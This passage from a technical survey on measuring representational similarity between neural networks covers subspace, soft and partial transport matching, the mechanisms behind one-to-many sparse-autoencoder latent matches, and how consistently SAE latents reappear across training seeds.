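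Exact equality never holds in practice, so they also define approximate matches. Each unit's vector must lie close to the other group's subspace, at a distance of at most t times the vector's own length, where t is a tolerance between 0 and 1. This must hold in both directions. The union of two matches is always a match, so there is a unique largest one, and a simple pruning algorithm finds it:

1. Start with all the units of both networks.
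2. Remove each unit in A that is too far from the subspace of B's remaining units.
3. Remove each unit in B that is too far from the subspace of A's remaining units.
4. Repeat until no more units drop out.

The similarity of the two layers is the share of their units that remain in the largest match. Another algorithm breaks this match down into "simple" matches, which are not unions of smaller ones. The networks match unit by unit if most simple matches contain one unit from each network, but only as wholes if all the simple matches are large.

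Wang and colleagues compared networks with different seeds from the VGG and ResNet families on CIFAR-10 (a set of small labelled images) and ImageNet. Similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deeper networks. It was higher near the input and often near the output, which they attribute to the networks sharing the same input images and target labels. Even in these layers, few simple matches were small.

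This conflicts much less than it seems to with Li and colleagues' conclusion that networks share subspaces but not the individual directions within them. Li and colleagues had usable regression results only for conv1 and conv2, close to the input, where Wang and colleagues also found more similarity. The two studies also used very different standards. A counterpart with a correlation of 0.5 passes the cut-off in the table above, but it leaves 87% of the unit's length unexplained (√(1 − 0.5²)), so on its own it would fail any tolerance below 0.87.

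The definition can also exclude one-to-many matches. In the worked example, pruning first removes a3, which nothing in B can reproduce. It then removes b2 and b3. The subspace of a2 is a single line, and b2's distance from it is 0.71 times b2's length, so b2 and b3 survive only if the tolerance is at least 0.71. Without them, nothing in B can reproduce a2, so pruning removes a2 as well. Only a1 and b1 remain, for a similarity of 2/7, even though b2 and b3 together reproduce a2 perfectly. More generally, as Wang and colleagues note, an exact match between linearly independent units has the same number of units on both sides, so a clean one-to-two split can never be an exact match.

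Low similarity by this measure can mean either that two networks differ completely or that one divides its features more finely than the other. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learn different representations or subspace matching is the wrong metric.

The number of inputs also affects matching. With fewer inputs than units, the vectors of one network can span the entire space, so everything matches trivially. With n units and d inputs, a random vector lies about √(1 − n/d) times its length from an n-dimensional subspace, or 0.71 times its length for 100 units and 200 inputs. A generous tolerance therefore requires many more inputs than units.

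### Soft matching

Soft matching returns to individual units but lets each one divide its weight among several partners. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, introduced it mainly to compare networks of different sizes. They describe it as a shipping problem between warehouses:

1. Give each of A's n units a stock of 1/n, and each of B's m units a demand of 1/m.
2. Set the cost of shipping from unit j to unit k to the squared distance between their activation vectors. If all vectors have length 1, this equals 2 × (1 − similarity).
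3. Find the cheapest transport plan that ships all the stock and meets all the demand.

The entry P_jk of the plan is the amount that goes from unit j to unit k. The total cost (or its square root) measures how different the two networks are and is the same in both directions.

Nearest-counterpart scores lack this symmetry, and they favour wide networks. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two three-unit networks, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a six-unit network, Z, that contains a copy of every unit in both. X and Y each have a perfect nearest-counterpart score of 1 with Z, but they score 0 with each other. One-to-one assignment that leaves Z's surplus units out has the same flaw. Soft matching gives Z a score of 0.5 with both X and Y, because half of Z's units have to be matched to units unlike them. The nearest-counterpart score is still the right one for testing whether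 Z contains everything in X.

When two networks have the same number of units, the best soft matching is one-to-one, unless there are ties. Every unit has the same weight, so splitting a unit's weight across several others never improves the match. Soft matching therefore can't detect a one-to-many match between two SAEs of the same width. When the networks differ in size, it does split units, but partly just because the weights wouldn't add up otherwise.

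This happens in the worked example. Each unit in A has a weight of 4/12, and each in B needs 3/12. One of the cheapest plans, in twelfths, is:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The plan does send a2's weight to its two halves. But although a1 and b1 are identical, b1 can take only three quarters of a1's weight, so the rest must go to other units. And since b2 and b3 together have more weight than a2, they also receive weight from a3. As a result, 5/12 of the weight connects units with a similarity of 0. If the related units had matching weights, only 4/12 would be unavoidable.

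### Weighting units by energy

The remedy is to weight each unit by how much it contributes to the activations. Suvorikova and colleagues do this for SAE latents. With h_j as the activation of latent j, its weight in the first SAE is

a_j = E[h_j²] / Σ_l E[h_l²]

and b_k is the corresponding weight in the second SAE. With decoder directions of length 1, E[h_j²] is the energy of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. The transport plan P is the non-negative table whose rows sum to the weights a_j, whose columns sum to the weights b_k, and which minimises

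Σ P_jk c_jk + ε KL(P ‖ ab)

Here c_jk = 2 × (1 − activation similarity). The second term measures how far the plan is from the table with entries a_j b_k, which spreads each latent over all the latents on the other side in proportion to their weights. A positive ε therefore makes the plan more spread out, but also makes it unique and quick to compute. The computation starts with the table a_j b_k exp(−c_jk / ε), rescales the rows to their required sums, then the columns, and repeats until both are right.

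In the worked example, the weights are now 4/12 for each unit in A, and 4/12, 2/12, 2/12 and 4/12 in B. With ε = 0, the cheapest plan is:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All of a1's weight goes to b1, and a2's divides evenly between b2 and b3, so the plan recovers the split exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when a latent splits into any number of pieces with the same decoder direction, and no other latents are involved, each piece receives a share of the weight equal to its share of the energy. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, so the shares may differ. Spreading also blurs the shares. With ε = 0.30, which Suvorikova and colleagues used for their main comparison, b1 would receive 96% of a1's weight in this example, and b2 and b3 together would receive 91% of a2's.

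Dividing the plan's entry P_jk by a_j gives the share of latent j's weight that goes to latent k, and dividing it by b_k gives the share of k's weight that comes from j. Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents from different seeds that both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second latent is therefore about 1.8 times as heavy and also receives weight from other latents, which a single similarity score would not show.

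Energy weighting can also force bad matches, because one very active unrelated unit can disturb every match in the plan. Suppose b4 had four times as much energy as a1 instead of the same amount. B's weights would then be 1/6, 1/12, 1/12 and 2/3. Although a1 and b1 are still identical, b1 could receive only half of a1's weight, and the other half would have to go to b4.

Suvorikova and colleagues derive a lower bound on this effect. If one sorts the latents of both SAEs into corresponding groups, the weight that must cross from one group to another is at least half the sum of the differences between the groups' weights. For instance, if latents for dialogue carry 60% of the energy in one SAE and 50% in the other, at least 10% of the weight must cross, however similar the latents are.

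The choice of matching procedure can affect conclusions as much as the choice of similarity measure. Suvorikova and colleagues compared family and animal stories using several procedures on the same activation similarities. The difference between the topics was 15.0 standard errors with energy weights, 6.9 with nearest counterparts, 1.5 with uniform weights and 1.1 with one-to-one assignment. Each procedure estimates a different quantity, so these numbers don't rank the methods. But with one-to-one assignment alone, they would have found no clear difference between the topics.

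### Leaving units unmatched

All the transport plans so far match everything, so a3 has to go somewhere. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, drop this requirement. Their plan ships only a chosen share s of the total weight:

- each row sums to at most 1/n
- each column sums to at most 1/m
- all entries together sum to s

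The cheapest plan leaves out the pairs that fit worst, and a unit whose row or column is close to zero counts as unmatched.

Kapoor and colleagues give all units equal weight, but the same idea works with energy weights. With energy weights and s = 2/3, the plan for the worked example is entirely correct. It matches a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 and b3, and leaves out a3 and b4. With uniform weights, the related pairs can carry only 7/12 of the total, so s = 2/3 would still force 1/12 into a spurious match.

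In practice, nobody knows the right share in advance. Kapoor and colleagues choose it with an elbow rule:

1. Compute the cheapest plan and its cost ζ for an evenly spaced series of shares between 0 and 1.
2. At each share, compute the bend in the cost curve, ζ_next − 2ζ + ζ_previous.
3. Choose the share with the largest bend.

The cost should rise slowly while good matches remain and steeply once the plan has to include bad ones. In the worked example with energy weights, the cost is 0 at s = 1/3, 0.20 at s = 2/3 and 0.86 at s = 1. The bend is larger at 2/3 (0.47) than at 1/3 (0.20), so the rule picks s = 2/3.

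Kapoor and colleagues tested the rule on simulated networks of 120 and 190 units, where 100 units in each had a true counterpart and the rest were noise. The elbow was at a matched share of 90/190, or about 0.47. Under uniform weights, the 100 true pairs could account for a share of 100/190, or about 0.53, so the rule set the share slightly too low and dropped some good matches along with the noise. The matched share also differs from the proportion of units with a counterpart, which is 83% in the smaller network and 53% in the larger.

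A second simulation shows how forced matching can lead to the wrong conclusion. A reference network has 100 units, and a researcher wants to know which of two candidates resembles it more:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Units that match the reference | 100 | 80 |
| Other units | 60 | 20 |
| Score when everything must match | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Score with partial matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

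The scores are average correlations between matched units. Candidate A contains a counterpart for every reference unit, but forced matching scores candidate B higher because of how the units are weighted. Each of candidate A's 160 units has a weight of 1/160, so its 100 true pairs can account for only 62.5% of the total weight, while candidate B's 80 true pairs can account for 80%. Partial matching excludes most of the noise and scores candidate A higher.

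Whether A is the right answer depends on the question. Kapoor and colleagues define the better model as the one that shares more units with the reference, and treat the extra units as noise. If the extra units were real features that the reference lacks, a researcher might well count them as a difference. Partial scores are also easy to inflate, because dropping the worst pairs always raises the average. In the worked example, a matched share of 1/3 would give a perfect score based on a1 and b1 alone, so a partial score means little unless the matched share is reported with it.

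The elbow rule is less convincing on real data. Kapoor and colleagues note that it fails when the cost curve is smooth, and that a typical symptom is a chosen share close to either end of the range. They tested the method on brain scans of two people looking at the same photographs. The correct answer is partly known, because a voxel (a small volume of tissue) in one person's visual area should match voxels in the same area of the other person's brain. For 11 of the 15 pairs of areas, the method kept at least 95% of the voxels, which looks much like the symptom they describe. In ten of those cases, the share of correct matches improved by at most 0.01.

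It improved more when the rule dropped many voxels. For one pair of areas, for example, it rose from 0.881 to 0.971 with 71% of voxels kept. But at the stricter of two cut-offs, discarding voxels with unreliable responses did better than partial matching in eight of the 15 cases and worse in six. For networks whose match quality declines gradually, reporting results for several shares is probably safer than relying on one elbow.

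Kapoor and colleagues also compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. They used partial matching to find the units with the worst matches. Removing these units improved the alignment of the rest almost as much as removing units chosen by a far slower search, which tests the removal of one unit at a time. They then generated images that strongly excite individual units. The two images in each pair were nearly identical for the best-matched 10% of pairs and clearly different for the worst 10%. They compared the images only by eye, but the images played no part in the matching.

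Partial matching can give inconsistent distances when there are more than two models. Ordinary soft matching satisfies the triangle inequality, so if X is close to Z and Z is close to Y, X can't be far from Y. Partial matching doesn't guarantee this. In Khosla and Williams's example, a six-unit network Z contains copies of X and Y. With a share of 1/2, Z counts as identical to both, although X and Y have nothing in common. Distances from partial matching are therefore a poor basis for sorting many models into families.

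The running time of both methods grows roughly as n³ log n for n units, so doubling n makes the computation take more than eight times as long. The elbow rule also repeats the computation for every share it tries. The computation is manageable for layers with a few hundred channels but hard for SAEs with tens of thousands of latents.

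## What can produce a one-to-many match

A transport plan or a regression may link one unit to several because of the SAEs, the shape of the concept or the way the models pack features into neurons. The calculations below treat five possible mechanisms separately and in idealised form, but real groups of units often show a mixture of them.

### Splitting

Feature splitting became known through Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a small language model. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. In their dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents together covered the same strings. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when the researchers decoded the strings, they found that it fired where the encoded data was ordinary text.

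The letter and digit latents predicted almost the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave less weight to digits. This fits how the tokenizer works: it merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The larger dictionary therefore captured a distinction that matters for the model's predictions.

A larger dictionary may have narrower latents simply because a combined latent is sparser, as in Leask and colleagues' blue-square example.

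As noted earlier, the activation similarity between a broad latent and a piece of it is the square root of the piece's share of the energy. The reason is that the product of their activations averages to the piece's own energy, m_i. If the broad latent's energy is m, the similarity is

m_i / √(m × m_i) = √(m_i / m)

If a latent splits into two equal pieces, each piece scores 0.71, but if it splits into four, each scores only 0.5. A 60:40 split gives scores of 0.77 and 0.63. A piece needs at least 49% of the energy to pass a cut-off of 0.7, so at most two pieces can pass. Four equal pieces together match the original latent perfectly, but all five latents would count as unmatched under this cut-off.

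An easy way to check for a split is to add up the activations of the candidate pieces and compare the sum with the activations of the broad latent. In a clean split, the two have a similarity of 1, and the pieces never fire together.

Researchers with dictionaries of three or more widths can also check whether matching the smallest dictionary directly to the largest gives the same result as going through a middle one. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that in clean, repeated splits the shares multiply. If a latent splits in half and each half splits in half again, each final piece receives a quarter of the original weight by either route. If the two routes disagree substantially and the plans have little spreading, something other than clean splitting is probably involved.

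In the idealised model, all the pieces also have the same decoder direction, whereas the pieces of a real split have only roughly the same direction. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for the token "P", each for a different context, with different effects on the neurons and on the output.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes feature absorption, which can occur when a specific feature implies a general one. For example, if a word is "snake", it begins with S. Suppose SAE A has a latent for each of these features, and both fire on "snake". In SAE B, the "begins with S" latent doesn't fire on "snake", but the "snake" latent's decoder direction combines the directions of A's two latents, so the reconstruction is the same.

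Training favours B because it is sparser. If A's two latents each fire at strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, A's total activation is 2. B produces the same result with one latent at strength √2, or about 1.41, so a penalty on total activation is smaller for B. Under a TopK rule, B would also use one of its k places instead of two.

Suppose further that "snake" accounts for a quarter of the energy of A's "begins with S" latent. The cheapest transport plan, with energy weights and no spreading, is:

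| | B: begins with S, except "snake" | B: "snake" and its first letter |
|---|---|---|
| A: begins with S | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A: "snake" | 0 | 0.2 |

The general latent in A has a weight of 0.8, and the plan assigns 0.2 of that, or 25%, to B's "snake" latent. B's "snake" latent has absorbed the same share of the general latent's energy. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two shares are equal for any isolated pair of this kind. In a full dictionary, as with splitting, the plan gives only an estimate of the absorbed share.

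The two "snake" latents have an activation similarity of 1 but a decoder similarity of 0.71, because B's direction lies halfway between A's two. If the first letter contributed twice as strongly as the rest, the decoder similarity would drop to 0.45. An activation similarity of 1 with a much lower decoder similarity is therefore a useful warning sign of a one-to-many match.

The general latents are easier to misjudge because their activation similarity of 0.87 and decoder similarity of 1 pass any common cut-off for a one-to-one match. But someone who moved the label "begins with S" from A to B would get a detector that never fires on "snake".

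Matching by effects can hide absorption completely. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which the general and specific directions push the output in opposite ways and the general contribution is twice as strong. B's absorbing latent therefore pushes the output in the general direction, and its effect similarity with A's specific latent is −1. The optimal plan instead matches A's specific latent with B's remaining general latent, even though the two never fire together.

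Absorption is common. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) measured it with a first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues devised. The strict version counts cases where all of a letter's main latents fall below a threshold while another latent explains a substantial part of the letter's representation. The lowest rate among three common types of SAE trained on GPT-2 Small was 21.4%, and the rate for an SAE on Mistral-7B was 17.0%.

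### Different directions in the same subspace

Two SAEs can also cover the same plane with different axes. Suppose A's latents have the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B's are rotated 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every cosine between a direction in A and one in B is 0.71 or −0.71, so no pair stands out. But each SAE's two directions span the plane. For example, the point (1, 2) is 1 times A's first direction plus 2 times its second, or 2.12 times B's first direction plus 0.71 times its second.

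The cosines get smaller as more axes mix. A direction that mixes d axes evenly has a cosine of 1/√d with each, which is 0.58 for three axes. With three axes, only one of the new directions can be an even mixture if they are all at right angles to each other, because the dot product of two even mixtures is a sum of three terms, each ⅓ or −⅓, and can't be zero.

Projecting each direction onto the subspace spanned by the other SAE's group shows whether the two groups span the same subspace. If they do, each projection has length 1. If the other group's directions are also at right angles to each other, each direction's squared cosines with them add up to 1, as in 0.5 + 0.5 or ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓.

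Large groups pass this test too easily. In a space of 768 dimensions, a four-dimensional subspace contains about 0.07 of a random direction's length, while a 100-dimensional subspace contains about 0.36. A result for a large group therefore needs a comparison with random directions.

The example only partly applies to most real SAEs, because their latent activations are never negative. A's two latents can then reach only a quarter of the plane, and B's two reach a different quarter that overlaps A's by 45 degrees. B cannot reach (1, 0), for example, because its second latent would need an activation of −0.71. Two latents in one SAE can therefore replace two in another only for some inputs, and covering a whole plane takes at least three.

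Inside the wedge, the latents nearly always fire together, unlike the pieces of a split latent. If the inputs are spread evenly along an arc across the wedge, the latents' pairwise activation similarities range from 0.53 to 0.98. The most similar pair has a decoder cosine of only 0.71, so co-activation can make rotated latents look like near-duplicates.

Dalili and Mahdavi show why SAEs that penalise total activation can learn mixed directions even when a set of axes at right angles already covers the subspace. A penalty with weight λ shrinks each active latent by λ, which leaves a reconstruction error of λ along each axis. In a plane, an extra direction halfway between the axes reduces the loss from this error at a rate of √2 × λ per unit of activation, while adding a penalty of only λ per unit, so including it lowers the total loss.

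The result applies to every direction in the subspace except the axes, so it doesn't determine a unique set of extra directions, and two training runs could plausibly add different ones. However, the proof assumes that inputs spread evenly in all directions within the subspace and that the activations are optimal for each input. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

### Curved and multidimensional concepts

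Some concepts have a shape that takes more than one direction to describe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies curved, low-dimensional structures in a model's activations, where nearby points have similar meanings. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the days of the week form a ring. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

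Suppose a concept forms a ring of radius 1 in a plane. SAE A has four latents, which point east, north, west and south. If two can fire at once, SAE A can reconstruct every point on the ring exactly. In SAE B, only one latent can fire at a time, so each latent has to cover its own arc of the ring. If a point lies at an angle θ from a latent's direction, the latent reconstructs it with an error of sin θ. With six evenly spaced latents, the error is at most 0.5, and with twelve it is at most 0.26.

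If the points lie evenly around the ring, A's east latent matches B's twelve latents like this:

| Angle between the latents | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.57 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.04 |

The match fades gradually, so the group has no natural boundary. A's north latent also overlaps with some of the same latents in B. The correspondence is clean only between all four latents in A, taken together, and all twelve in B.

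Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for features with d dimensions. If at most k latents can fire for the feature, k is less than d and the feature varies in all d dimensions, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where ε is the largest allowed error relative to the length of the vector. For the ring, d is 2 and k is 1, so halving the error doubles this bound. For a feature with four dimensions and k = 1, halving the error multiplies it by eight. Once k reaches d, the SAE needs only d latents, provided that their activations can be negative.

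In a simulation with known features, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that accounted for 90% of an SAE's representation of each feature. When they cut the number of latents that could fire on an input from 64 to 32, the count rose from about 32 to about 647 for features with 16 dimensions, but stayed near 8 for features with four. The features were the same at both settings, so the sparsity setting alone can make a match look about 20 times more fragmented.

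Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved concept:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the shape, and its members fire together.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own region, and they rarely fire together.
- Dilution: many latents with overlapping regions fire, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

To tell these apart, they fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets. Let s_i be 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model makes the probability of a firing pattern proportional to

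exp(Σ C_ij s_i s_j + Σ r_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term r_i accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling C_ij is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the others. Capture gives mostly positive couplings, shattering gives strongly negative ones and dilution gives a mixture.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a concept took many more latents than the subspace containing it has dimensions. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Each digit latent fires in every decade, so if one dictionary relied more on digit latents and another more on decade latents, their latents would match only as groups.

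The usual similarity measures can fail to identify such a group. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and tested which measures could sort the nine by concept. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that another does both worked, but decoder cosine and Pearson correlation did not. The test was small and the latents were chosen in advance, but it is unsurprising that decoder cosine failed. Opposite sides of a ring have opposite directions, so a search for similar directions would never group them together.

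Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain part of the instability between training runs, because many sets of pieces can cover the same shape equally well. They also warn that grouping latents after training is unreliable when some latents take part in several concepts.

An alternative is to build the groups into the SAE, as Dalili and Mahdavi do by switching whole groups of decoder directions on and off together. In an ordinary SAE for Mistral-7B, they selected 77 latents that respond to month names, and the 12 main ones accounted for 28% of the activation. In their own SAE, they selected eight groups, and the two main ones accounted for 67%. The strict absorption rate also fell, from 21.4% to 8.7% in GPT-2 and from 17.0% to 4.4% in Mistral-7B.

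In GPT-2, this made reconstruction slightly worse and written descriptions less accurate. Matching such groups might be much less arbitrary than matching pieces, but two runs would still have to learn the same groups.

### Superposition

The mechanisms so far concern how an SAE divides up what a model represents. Superposition can also cause a mismatch when one compares neurons directly, without an SAE.

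Suppose three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, are independent and each has a variance of 1. A neuron in one network has activation f₁ + f₂, and a neuron in another has activation f₁ + f₃. Their covariance is 1 and each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is 1/2. Both networks contain f₁, but the same correlation could also occur if they had only loosely related features.

Two layers can also represent all the same features without being able to fully predict each other's neurons. Suppose one layer has the neurons f₁ + f₂ and f₁ + f₃, and the other has f₁ + f₂ and f₂ + f₃. Each feature has its own direction in both layers, so a feature that is active on its own can be identified from either layer. The first neurons match exactly. But f₁ + f₃ correlates at 0.5 with both neurons in the other layer, and the best weighted sum of the two explains only a third of its variance. In a clean split or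 rotation, the right group of neurons would predict it completely.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) work out how such mixing affects one-to-one matching. If one network has a separate neuron for each feature and the other mixes n features evenly in each neuron, the best correlation is 1/√n, or about 0.58 when n = 3. They also prove that the match becomes perfect if one can recover the original features exactly from both networks. Exact recovery requires sparse features and mixing that meets certain conditions, which a later section covers.

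Longon and colleagues first tested the idea on pairs of toy networks that compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature was active on 10% of inputs, and the two networks in a pair differed only in their random seeds. The researchers could read from the weights which features each neuron represented. The two networks combined their shared features differently, so almost every neuron's mixture of those features had a best match below 0.5 in the other network.

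Next, they trained an SAE on each network and compared the soft-matching score for the neurons with the score for the SAE latents. They did the same with pairs of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using the ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 architectures.

| Networks | Score with SAE latents instead of neurons |
|---|---|
| Toy, 8 neurons | lower |
| Toy, 16 neurons | higher |
| Toy, 32 neurons | higher, approaching 1 |
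| ResNet50, middle layer | lower |
| ResNet50, deep layer | higher |
| ViT-B/16, middle layer | higher |
| ViT-B/16, deep layer | higher, by a larger margin |

Longon and colleagues suspect that the score fell in the smallest toy networks because the two seeds represented few of the same features. For the middle layer of ResNet50, they suggest that the features were already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors lowered the score more than further separation raised it. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and a theory that can explain both decreases and increases in the score is hard to refute.

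The rises are more informative than the falls. SAE latents can split, absorb and rotate, so replacing neurons with latents adds new sources of mismatch. A higher score despite this suggests that superposition had obscured a substantial part of the correspondence. However, nobody knows the true features of the image classifiers, and as Longon and colleagues note, the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of recovering the ones the networks use.

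Regression results broadly agree but are also mixed. SAE latents from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But when Longon and colleagues predicted one network's SAE latents from the other's, the predictions were worse than those from neurons to neurons, except in the 32-neuron toy networks. They attribute this to the combined errors of two SAEs. A better one-to-one match after disentangling therefore doesn't mean that the SAEs have preserved everything the networks share.

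### Telling the mechanisms apart

A single similarity score isn't enough to identify what produced a one-to-many match. A value of 0.58, for example, could come from a latent that splits into three equal pieces, a direction that mixes three axes evenly, or a neuron that mixes three features.

The table shows what to expect when each mechanism acts alone. It assumes that decoder directions are in the same space, which for different models requires a fitted map. The effect column also assumes that the rest of the model is roughly linear. Under that assumption, Suvorikova and colleagues' product formula applies, and an effect similarity equals the activation similarity times a cosine that depends on the output.

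| Mechanism | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity | Effect similarity | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Near 1 between the broad latent and each piece | Square root of each piece's share of energy | About the same as activation similarity | Add up the pieces' activations. The sum should match the broad latent, and the pieces should rarely fire together. |
| Absorption | High for the general pair, lower for the specific pair | Fairly high for the general pair, near 1 for the specific pair | High for the general pair, but possibly low or negative for the specific pair | List the inputs that the general latent misses. They should be of one specific kind, and the latent that fires there should partly point in the general direction. |
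| Rotation in a subspace | Moderate with several latents (0.71 for two axes, 0.58 for three) | Often high with several latents, which fire together | Anything up to the activation similarity, with either sign | Project each direction onto the other group's subspace. The length should be near 1 and well above the value for random directions. |
| Curved concept | Falls gradually along the concept | Low to moderate, and also falls gradually | No larger than activation similarity, and strongest for neighbouring values | Order the inputs along the concept, such as from Monday to Sunday, and plot where each latent fires. Then compare the groups as wholes. |
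| Superposition | Not applicable to single neurons | Moderate with several neurons (0.5 if each mixes two features and they share one) | Often weak, because each neuron also has the effects of its other features | Train SAEs on both networks and match again, with untrained SAEs as a control. The score should rise. |

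## How much mismatch appears within a single model

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model learn different sets of latents, although ideally their latents would differ only in order. Differences between models can't explain this mismatch, because both SAEs are trained on identical activations. The mismatch therefore shows how much disagreement to expect from the SAEs alone when comparing two different models.

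### Different seeds, same data

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP (the block of neurons in a layer). They trained each SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

One study matched latents one-to-one between SAEs twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cos

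ines were at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, they shared 30%.

The share barely changed when the researchers paired each latent with its nearest counterpart instead, so forced pairings don't explain these low figures. The cosine similarities also formed two clusters, one of close pairs and one of nearly unrelated pairs. An earlier write-up by EleutherAI, where both researchers work, gave 53% rather than 42% for what seems to be the same set-up and rule, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

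Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of unmatched latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. So some latents must recur in almost every SAE, while others rarely recur.

Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this latent's description could tell with about 87% accuracy whether it fired on a passage, compared with 50% for guessing. The latent's alignment with its assigned partner in the other SAE was just 0.10. On average, though, latents that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions.

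### How often each latent reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs from different seeds on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 fire on each token. They picked one SAE as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / 95

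The mean was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. Up to a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

The mean reappearance probability is also the average share of latents that have a counterpart in one other SAE. It is therefore tempting to compare it with Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies differ in several ways:

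| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M; Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | MLP output | Residual stream |
| Width | 32,768; about 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Matching rule | Same partner by encoder and by decoder, one-to-one | Nearest decoder direction |
| Cut-off | 0.7 for both cosines | 0.7 for the decoder cosine |
| Share with a counterpart | 42%; 30% | About 75% |

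The one-to-one rule accounts for very little of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried this rule, and the sets of latents matched under the two rules overlapped by 98%.

The model and width don't account for the whole gap either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and at layer 7, 57% of the latents were stable. Since each stable latent reappears at least 95% of the time, the mean share that reappears must be at least 54%, above the 42% figure. The rest of the gap must come from the kind of activations, the training set-up or the extra condition on the encoder, which can only lower the share. The two headline figures therefore don't show that SAEs are more reproducible on GPT-2 than on Pythia.

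Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, as expected, but the written descriptions of latents could still score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

### What the unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to detect spelling rather than meaning. A typical description was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable latent and "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions" for a stable one. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, 39% of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of those for stable latents. GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds from descriptions alone with 88% accuracy,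 although the test had only 100 examples.

To find out how much each kind matters, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random:

1. Pick N stable latents, or 4N unstable ones to make up for their lower firing rate.
2. Set their activations to zero and reconstruct the model's activations from the remaining latents.
3. Measure how much of the variance in the activations the reconstruction still explains.
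4. Put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.
5. Repeat with ten random draws for each N.

At these average firing rates, the 4N unstable latents fire more often in total than the N stable ones (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, against 0.44%). Even so, removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the predictions far more. The test controls for how often latents fire but not for how strongly. Stable latents more often reach high activations, which may explain part of the difference.

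Suvorikova and colleagues reused the SAEs from their topic comparison, which covered six combinations of model and width across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. For each combination, they ranked the latents on neutral text by energy, which reflects both how often and how strongly a latent activates. They then split the latents into groups holding about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total energy and measured how much each group added to the transport cost between seeds.

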